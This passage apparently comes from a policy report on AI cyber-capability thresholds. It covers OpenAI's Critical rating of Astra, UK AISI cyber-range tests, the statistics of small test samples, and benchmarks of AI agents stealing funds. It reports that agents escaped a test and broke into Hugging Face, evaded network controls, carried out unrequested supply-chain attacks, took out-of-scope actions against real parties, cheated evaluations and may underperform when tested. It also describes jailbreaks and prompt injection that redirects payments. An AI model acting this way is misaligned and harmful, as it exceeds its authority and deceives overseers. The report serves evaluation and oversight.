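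OpenAI was also dealing with a July incident in which its agents escaped from a cyber test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release. The largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

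Four days after restarting that run, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
- Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days along the way.
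- In assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to run commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

This is strong evidence that Astra can find and use zero-days in well-defended software, but weaker evidence that it meets the threshold as worded, which requires success in "many" critical systems without human intervention. The published examples cover only a few programs, and OpenAI doesn't explain how much the experts helped. The company apparently judged that a model this good would succeed against other systems too. That seems reasonable and cautious, but another company with the same results could have rated its model only High.

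OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September, after the government review. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version with stronger refusals and monitoring, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals. If an attacker tried ten unrelated jailbreaks, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the probability that at least one worked would be:

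1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has classifiers and can ban accounts. But the calculation shows why refusals alone would not be enough for a Critical model.

OpenAI gave a second model rated Critical, GPT-6 Cyber, to a much smaller group than Astra. Mehraj reported on 5 November, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, that only selected customers approved for advanced security work could use it. Both models had the same rating, so the difference in access came from their safeguards and purposes.

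### Where financial theft would fall

OpenAI has no threshold for stealing money. If a model emptied most of the accounts at a mock bank in a test, its rating would depend on how it stole the money.

| How the model got the money | Likely OpenAI cyber level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Broke through strong defences in a new way, after one general instruction | Critical | Fits the second condition |
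| Automated a familiar kind of intrusion against decent defences | High | Removes a bottleneck for attackers |
| Logged in with passwords that criminals had already stolen | Unclear | Little or no defence to overcome |
| Persuaded customers to send the money | Probably neither | Persuasion is outside the framework |

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it didn't think the risks fit its definition of severe harm. The framework still covers deception in a research category called long-range autonomy, but only as one part of a long attack that a model carries out unaided. None of the four results would cross a threshold under Anthropic's policy.

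A model rated Critical because it can break into browsers is probably also useful for stealing from banks. But none of OpenAI's published tests of Astra for the Critical designation involved moving money, which also requires getting past fraud checks and withdrawing the funds before anyone freezes them. A model that was worse at hacking but very good at deceiving bank customers might steal more and still get a lower rating.

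OpenAI could create a separate category for theft if the risk met its five criteria. The criteria include a plausible path to severe harm and a way to measure the capability. The path is plausible because agents can already use websites and payment systems, and testers can measure the capability by counting the mock accounts an agent empties. The harm must also be new, meaning criminals could not have done it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Whether theft meets that criterion would depend on the test results.

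The other two criteria are harder for theft to meet. Severe harm means hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Banks can freeze or reverse many transfers, although cryptocurrency payments are usually final. The best argument for including theft is that OpenAI's figure refers to economic damage, which can exceed the sum stolen. A $5 billion theft could do far more damage than that if it made millions of people withdraw their savings. Still, OpenAI would need evidence that such a panic was plausible, and most thefts would be much too small to cause one.

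### Thresholds that a company can revise

The main objection to relying on these policies is that the company that earns money from the release also writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can change the wording. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want thresholds set before testing, but that offers little protection if the company can revise them afterwards.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It admits that this had not yet happened.

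The argument has some force, because a pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk. But it also makes the commitment weakest under intense competition, when outsiders would most want to rely on it. Anthropic still promises that, if it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay a highly capable model until it no longer believes the lead is significant. OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

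Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July. In its public list of changes, Anthropic (2026) says the May version changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the danger more closely. That version took effect two weeks before the company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The change may well have been an improvement, and the timing doesn't prove otherwise, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is more accurate or just more convenient for the company.

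OpenAI had left part of its rule unwritten. Its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

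OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as a work in progress. OpenAI can argue that its August and September posts specified the missing safeguards. If so, it set the standard for Critical models while preparing to release one, and then decided that the model met it.

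Outside checks are limited. Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also approves the choice of reviewers, can request a review in other cases. The chief executive and another company officer normally make the final decision. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general alleges a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on that claim. OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside research groups access to internal models, code and staff, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord.

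### What restraint has cost the developers

Defenders of self-regulation reply that developers know their models best, because they can test versions without safeguards, examine a model while it is still in training and question the engineers who built it. OpenAI warned about Astra within days of the first results. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview when neither the law nor its own policy required it to, and a government with a poorly designed threshold might have missed the danger.

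The companies have also accepted delays and higher computing costs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. After an agent in training got around network controls on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended external cyber tests of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

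These are real costs, although neither company has published an estimate of the revenue it lost. They show that developers sometimes act against their short-term interests, but they are weaker evidence that the thresholds work. OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's suspension of tests followed incidents, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview on its own judgement. Astra's Critical rating did lead to extra safeguards and restricted access, but even the two-week training pause in August was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in. A company that relies on its own judgement can decide differently next time, especially if a rival is about to release something similar.

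Neither developer claims that its own policies are enough. In its policy, Anthropic favours outside bodies that would decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further on 30 November and proposed common thresholds for the industry, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold.

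OpenAI would base these thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity would be an even poorer measure of a model's ability to steal, because two models could predict text equally well while only one had the training and tools to take money from a bank.

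## How the UK's AI Security Institute tests for cyber attack capability

Developers run most of the tests for their own thresholds, and the US government keeps its test results secret. Some of the most detailed public evidence from outside the companies comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023. It works with developers voluntarily and often tests their models before release. Its reports show what is needed to demonstrate a capability, and how easily the conclusion can change with the number of attempts or the model version.

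### From single tasks to whole networks

AISI began by asking chatbots questions about hacking, then moved to capture-the-flag tasks. The easiest suit someone with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually take a specialist with ten or more years' experience. No model could complete these expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

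Even that score doesn't show that a model can attack a company. An intruder has to carry out dozens of steps across many machines and recover from mistakes, while each capture-the-flag task tests only one skill. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) adds that these tasks represent defensive monitoring poorly. AISI therefore stopped relying on adapted public challenges and built its own cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks.

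### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Its builders planted weaknesses that lead from one part of the network to the next. An AI agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the company for helping to design and build AISI's ranges.

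Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run that uses all of them at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI gives most models ten runs. Only a run that completes all 32 steps counts as a full success, but AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which separates models that fail early from those that nearly finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test in which the agent learned whether it had reached the final goal but got no hints about its progress.

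The test network has no security staff or active defensive software, and an agent isn't penalised for actions that would trigger security alerts in a real company. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. The test couldn't show how well it would do against good defences.

Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, with an average of 22 steps. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5, without explaining the change, and 6 in 10 for a later version of Mythos Preview. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*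 compares GPT-5.5's earlier score, 2 in 10, with Mythos Preview's later one, 6 in 10.

The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones on average. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got about as far as Opus 4.5 had.

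When several models finish a range nearly every time, it can no longer show which is best. It can still serve as a threshold, because the regulator only has to know whether a model meets it. But if every new frontier model does, the regulator needs a harder test to decide which ones to examine most closely.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building such a test, called Zero Energy. It imitates a firm that does sensitive commercial research, and it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, automated protection on its machines and no planted route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted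 no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. The models had to gain administrative control of the part of the simulated network that held research. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's other run early. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

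Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

AISI had misconfigured a router, so the models could reach internal systems from the start, although they had no passwords. The test therefore doesn't show whether they could have got in from outside. The testers had also disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' built-in protections, and nobody was watching for intruders.

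Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. He noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

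AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is a reasonable description of what the models could do on this network, since better tools or a human helper might have made them faster. But they might do worse in a real company with a security team.

### Attacks that nobody requested

In both ranges the testers tell the model to attack. In September, AISI reported on simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission. These attacks reach victims by tampering with software they rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the targets as simulated maintainers of open-source software. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that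 a pre-release version of Astra, without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, completed an unrequested attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures measure propensity as well as capability. A run counts only if the model chooses to attack and the attack then works:

completion rate = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose Astra attempted an attack in 40% of runs and succeeded in 73% of those attempts. It would then have completed the attack in 29.2% of all runs (0.40 × 0.73). Sol's lower figure could mean that it tried just as often but succeeded only about 16% of the time, which would make it a weaker attacker. It could also mean that Sol tried in only 9% of runs and succeeded in 70% of those, which would make it nearly as able as Astra but much less likely to attack. Testers can separate these explanations by counting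 attempts as well as completed attacks, and by rerunning the simulation with an instruction to attack.

The 29.2% figure is a minimum estimate of Astra's capability, because runs in which Astra never tried count as failures. It is evidence of Astra's propensity only in situations like the one AISI built. Socket describes another simulation, of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra was flagged 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times.

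AISI also saw this problem outside a simulation. During a cyber test that began on 25 July, agents took 19 actions beyond their permitted scope, some directed at real people and organizations. OpenAI said that two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that AISI concluded that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority inside a laboratory, as well as from people misusing public models. A review that begins shortly before release would come too late to prevent harm from agents inside a laboratory.

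### How much ten attempts can prove

Mythos Preview's first score was 3 successes in 10 attempts, or 30%, but luck plays a large part in so few attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely. The result is therefore consistent with a model that usually fails or one that succeeds in nearly two attempts out of three.

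Comparisons between models are just as uncertain. If the two Mythos Preview checkpoints were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in 20 runs at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one could not, so the evidence that it was better is stronger than this comparison alone suggests.

The same calculation applies to GPT-5.5's score of 3 out of 10 and the newer checkpoint's 6 out of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics considered GPT-5.5 about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The scores on The Last Ones are too close to show that the sceptics were wrong.

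A complete lack of success proves less than it seems to. If a model fails 20 times out of 20, the highest true rate p that is still plausible, by the usual one-sided 95% standard, comes from:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.14

A model that succeeds about one time in seven could therefore fail every run. Lowering the upper limit on a model's success rate to 3% would take about 100 failures in a row. By the same standard, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 78%.

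A modest success rate can still be dangerous, because attackers can try again. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, its probability of at least one success in five independent attempts is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A criminal who used the model once against each of five similar companies would probably break into at least one. Five attempts on the same company would be less likely to succeed, because the first failure might alert the defenders or the same obstacle might stop the model every time.

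### One success or a minimum rate

A regulator has to decide from results like these whether a model triggers government review. The table applies three possible rules to the scores on The Last Ones.

| Model | Full successes in 10 runs | 95% interval | At least 1 success | At least 3 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0–31% | Below | Below | Below |
| GPT-5.5, April report | 2 | 3–56% | Crossed | Below | Below |
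| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 | 7–65% | Crossed | Crossed | Below |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 | 7–65% | Crossed | Crossed | Below |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26–88% | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

A single extra success changes whether GPT-5.5 crosses the threshold under the middle rule. Mythos Preview is below the strictest rule's threshold in April and above it in May.

The one-success rule is logical because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task. It also accounts for attackers who can afford repeated attempts. At a 5% success rate and $85 a run, 14 independent attempts would cost about $1,190 and give a slightly better than even chance of success. But the rule becomes stricter as testers make more attempts. A model with a true success rate of 2% has an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and an 87% chance in 100, so a developer that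 wanted to avoid the threshold could run fewer tests.

A minimum success rate removes that incentive, because more attempts make the estimate more precise without making the threshold easier to reach. With only ten attempts, however, this test misses many dangerous models. A model whose true success rate is exactly 30% gets fewer than three successes about 38% of the time.

The two rules would work better together. One confirmed success could start a review, and the reviewers could then run 50 attempts to estimate the success rate before deciding on any restrictions. If 15 of the 50 succeeded, the interval would be about 18% to 45%, much narrower than after ten attempts. Either of GPT-5.5's scores would have triggered a review. The extra attempts needn't be expensive, since 100 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. AISI has released a tool that keeps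 testing where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough.

More runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. If the test itself is misleading, they produce a very precise wrong answer.

### Why a fairly harmless model can cross the line

Simulations without defenders are the most obvious cause of false alarms. An agent might complete The Last Ones while triggering security alerts at every step, even though a real security team would have shut it out within the hour. AISI can reduce this error by adding defenders to its ranges or by failing any run that triggers a set number of alerts.

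A model can also score well because its training data included the tasks or published solutions to them. This is a particular risk with public hacking challenges. It probably doesn't explain the Zero Energy result, because the models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might, for example, find an answer that the testers had left on the system by mistake. Someone therefore has to read the record of a successful run before counting it, especially if one success is enough to trigger a review. Even careful testers can also make the task easier by accident, as happened with Zero Energy's faulty router.

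### Why a dangerous model can stay below it

Weak elicitation causes the opposite error, making models look less capable than they are. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones. They raised the token budgets, let the models summarize earlier work when the context window filled up, and allowed repeated submissions. Larger budgets substantially improved results on several benchmarks, including the cyber ones. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the best models can do.

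AISI tested GPT-5.5 on six hacking tasks that would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the model solved five of them every time. When AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth every time as well. A regulator that saw only the first result might have concluded that the model couldn't do the sixth task.

The right test budget depends on the attacker. McFadyen and colleagues explain that large budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve, while small ones show what people with little money could do. Unless the threshold states a budget, testers could make a model cross it just by spending more.

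AISI notes that when a model gets stuck partway through a range, the test doesn't show whether the model lacks hacking skill or can't keep track of a long plan. This matters because an attacker might fix the planning problem with better software for managing the agent, without improving the model.

Refusals can also lower a model's score, so testers need a version without safeguards or a way past them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. Attackers can sometimes get past stronger protections too. AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

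A model that recognizes a test might deliberately underperform. In April, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated test environment and tried to hide from it where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It had plenty of information from which to work out that it was in a test, though this doesn't show that it would have cheated. AISI has also studied ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

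A model that recognizes a test could instead become bolder if it concludes that nothing real is at stake, which would inflate the rate of unrequested attacks. According to Abdullahi in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, AISI could not tell after the July incident whether the agents thought they were acting in the real world or in a fictional scenario.

A false alarm might delay a useful product by a few weeks, while a miss could give criminals a tool that the developer can't fully take back. That favours a low threshold for starting a review, provided the review is short. Restrictions that last for months need stronger evidence.

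### When to test again

A newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, scored 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones, up from 3. Anthropic's partners received the newer version, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported, so AISI's April results were for a different version from the one the partners were using. Reviewers should therefore test the exact version that the developer plans to release, and test it again after any further training that could improve the relevant skills. If the developer changes only the safeguards, as Anthropic apparently did with Fable 5, testers can repeat the safeguard tests and keep the capability result.

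An unchanged model can also become more dangerous, because somebody may build better tools for it or prices may fall until attackers can afford many more attempts. A developer can't notify the regulator of every such change, so a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months, would be more practical. In February, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A finding that a model is far behind the frontier probably won't stay useful for long if users can combine the model with tools from newer ones.

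Tests run after an open-weight model is released can warn defenders, but the model can't be recalled. AISI found in July that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, and Haigh expects open models to match Astra during 2027. Because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, testers have to include fine-tuning when they measure what it can do before release.

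AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. AISI should retest both Astra models on it, because all 23 of their successes came from a position it never meant to give them.

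## Experiments that measure AI theft in money

AISI's cyber ranges test whether a model can take over a network, but a thief still has to get money out of it. A few researchers have measured theft more directly, by counting the money an AI agent takes. Most tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency by fixed rules. Agents emptied many of these in simulation, often at a cost of a few dollars per attempt. There is much less evidence on bank accounts, and it is older. It consists mainly of one transfer through a real bank's website in 2024, with a researcher playing the victim, and a set of mock payments.

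### SCONE-bench

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues in a research programme at Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 smart contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each test, the researchers made a private copy of the blockchain and gave an agent 60 minutes to attack the contract. The agent succeeded if its balance of the blockchain's own currency rose by at least 0.1 units. The researchers also tested agents on contracts with no known flaws. They never attacked a live blockchain, so all the takings in this table are simulated.

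| Contracts | Models | Contracts exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 405 past hacks | Ten models combined | 207 (51%) | $550.1 million |
| 34 hacks after the models' training data ended | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 combined | 19 (56%) | $4.6 million |
| 20 hacks after 1 June 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 13 (65%) | $3.7 million |
| 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw | Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 2 | $3,694 |

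The $550.1 million figure is the least informative, because the models may have read about the older hacks in training. But they did about as well on hacks from after their training data ended, which suggests they didn't rely mainly on memory.

Two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, and the other 17 yielded about $22,000 each on average. Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between an exploit's complexity and its earnings, which depended on how much money the contract held. A dollar total therefore measures the wealth of the targets as well as the skill of the model.

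Measuring the money taken can still show differences between models that a success rate would miss. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited one of the two rich contracts, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it looked for other places where the same flaw could be used.

The researchers also report that the best models' takings on the 2025 hacks doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. Total takings rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million, while the share of contracts exploited rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%. Most of the growth in money therefore came from models exploiting a few high-value contracts. The researchers expect the doubling to level off.

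The researchers' broadest claim is that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain thefts of 2025 without human help. But the agents they tested had some advantages over real thieves. The researchers told them which contract to attack, and each contract was known to be vulnerable because a human thief had already robbed it. On the full benchmark, each model had eight attempts at each contract. Each agent also started with a million units of the blockchain's currency, worth more than $1 billion for Ether, although real attackers can often borrow what they need.

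### A profit of $218

The test on recent contracts removed the biggest of these advantages. On 3 October 2025, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts with no known flaws. They chose these from more than nine million contracts using simple filters, such as public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading.

Both agents found two previously unknown flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 once on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run, which left a simulated profit of $218.

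Other people soon found both flaws on the live blockchain. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the money that one flaw put at risk, an anonymous volunteer recovered it and returned it to its owners. A real attacker used the other flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

This is better evidence of an ability to steal than the $550.1 million, even though the sum is tiny. The agents had to search for victims, most of the targets were sound, and the researchers counted the cost of the failures. However, that cost includes only the fees for using the model, and a few hours of a programmer's time to build the agent would have cost more than the entire profit.

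### Gervais and Zhou's agent

Five months earlier, *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) described A1, a set of tools that lets an ordinary language model write an attack, run it on a copy of the blockchain and revise it after seeing the result. Gervais and Zhou tested six models twice on each of 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between April 2021 and April 2025, for a total of 432 runs.

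At least one model succeeded on 26 of the 36 contracts, including 17 (63%) of the 27 that came from an existing benchmark called VERITE. OpenAI's o3-pro did best, succeeding in 39 of its 72 runs at an average cost of $3.59 per run. The cheapest models cost a few cents per run and succeeded about one time in six. The 432 runs cost $335 in total and produced simulated takings of $9.33 million, counting only the best result for each contract.

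The apparent return of almost 28,000 to one in these figures depends heavily on a single contract, Uranium, which accounted for $8.59 million and which a thief had robbed of about $40 million in 2021. To check whether the models remembered old hacks, Gervais and Zhou deleted all the working parts of eight contracts and asked the models to name the flaw in each. The only two models that had exploited Uranium both confidently identified its flaw from what was left. This makes the largest sum in the study the least reliable, though it doesn't prove that the models were remembering the hack when they attacked the full contract.

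Five of the 36 hacks happened after o3-pro's training data ended. Gervais and Zhou's agent succeeded on all five, and its best results on them add up to about $120,000. That is much less than $9.33 million, but a thief would have spent only $335 to get it.

### EVMbench and 110 failures

EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) lists 117 flaws, while most other accounts give 120. The flaws come from 40 security audits, so many of the contracts may never have lost any money. EVMbench also differs from the 2025 studies in reporting success rates instead of dollars, although its graders check whether balances changed.

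According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the smart contract flaws in its exploit test. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* explains that this test covers only 24 flaws, a small part of the EVMbench collection. The best model at finding flaws, Claude Opus 4.6, found 45.6% of the full set.

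OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the collection and found at least four flaws labeled "high severity" that nobody could exploit in practice. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) raised a more serious problem in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They noted that about 36 of the 40 audits dated from before August 2025, so the newest models might have seen the answers in training. They then collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, when every model in their study had already been released.

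Five combinations of model and software each tried to repeat all 22 thefts, and none of the 110 pairings succeeded. The agents were much better at identifying the flaws, and the best one found 65% of them.

This result is hard to reconcile with Opus 4.5's 13 successes out of 20 on SCONE-bench. The gap is probably due partly to how much help the agents received. Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a large amount of starting money and details such as the contract's balances, while Peng and colleagues made their agents look up this information and obtain the necessary tokens themselves. The thefts were also different, and 22 is a small sample. Two of the three researchers have ties to BlockSec, a blockchain security company that could benefit from the conclusion that audits still need people, but it's hard to see how those ties could have produced a score of zero.

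So models of the same generation can appear competent or hopeless at theft, depending on the test conditions. This is the same elicitation problem as in AISI's tests, but here the results are measured in money. A little human help can also make a large difference. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which hints raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

The tests on the 22 thefts took place in late February and early March 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it evaluated on an updated version of SCONE-bench. The failures in the earlier tests are therefore weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 can do. A model that can find unknown flaws in a hardened browser, as GPT-6 Astra did, would probably do better on the 22 thefts.

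### A bank transfer by telephone

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading voice model, to a web browser and had it carry out five common telephone scams on real websites. One involved getting into a Bank of America account and transferring money out of it.

The researchers tried each scam five times. The agent succeeded in 9 of the 25 calls, or 36%. It completed the bank transfer in one of five attempts, on a call that took just over three minutes and cost $2.51 in model fees. The researchers confirmed that the money had moved but don't report how much. If the four failed calls cost about the same, the one successful transfer took about $12.55 in fees.

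In the experiment, a researcher played a credulous victim who handed over the password and the one-time security code when asked. It therefore tested whether the agent could hold a conversation and operate a bank's website at the same time, but not whether it could persuade a suspicious stranger, which is the hardest part of a scam. Five attempts, with one success, are also too few to estimate the success rate with any precision.

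The one-time code is supposed to stop a thief who has only the password, but in the single successful attempt it gave no protection once the customer read it out.

GPT-4o is now several generations old. Many of its failures came from mishearing passwords and usernames, or from trouble navigating the bank's complicated website. Fang and colleagues expected the models and their browsing tools to improve, and the models have since done so. The 20% success rate is best read as what was possible in 2024. A current version of the experiment would need to test real persuasion on volunteers who had agreed to join a study but didn't know which calls were fake.

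### Payments redirected by hidden instructions

An AI agent can also lose its own user's money. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a bill, and the file containing the bill also includes an instruction to send money to someone else. If the agent obeys, the thief gets the money without logging in to the customer's account. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an attacker can get an AI agent to carry out the attacker's goals in four simulated settings, one of them an online bank. The bank has 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Each task is paired with each goal, which gives 144 test cases. The accounts are fictitious, and an attack counts as a success if the agent carries out the attacker's goal,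 regardless of the sum involved.

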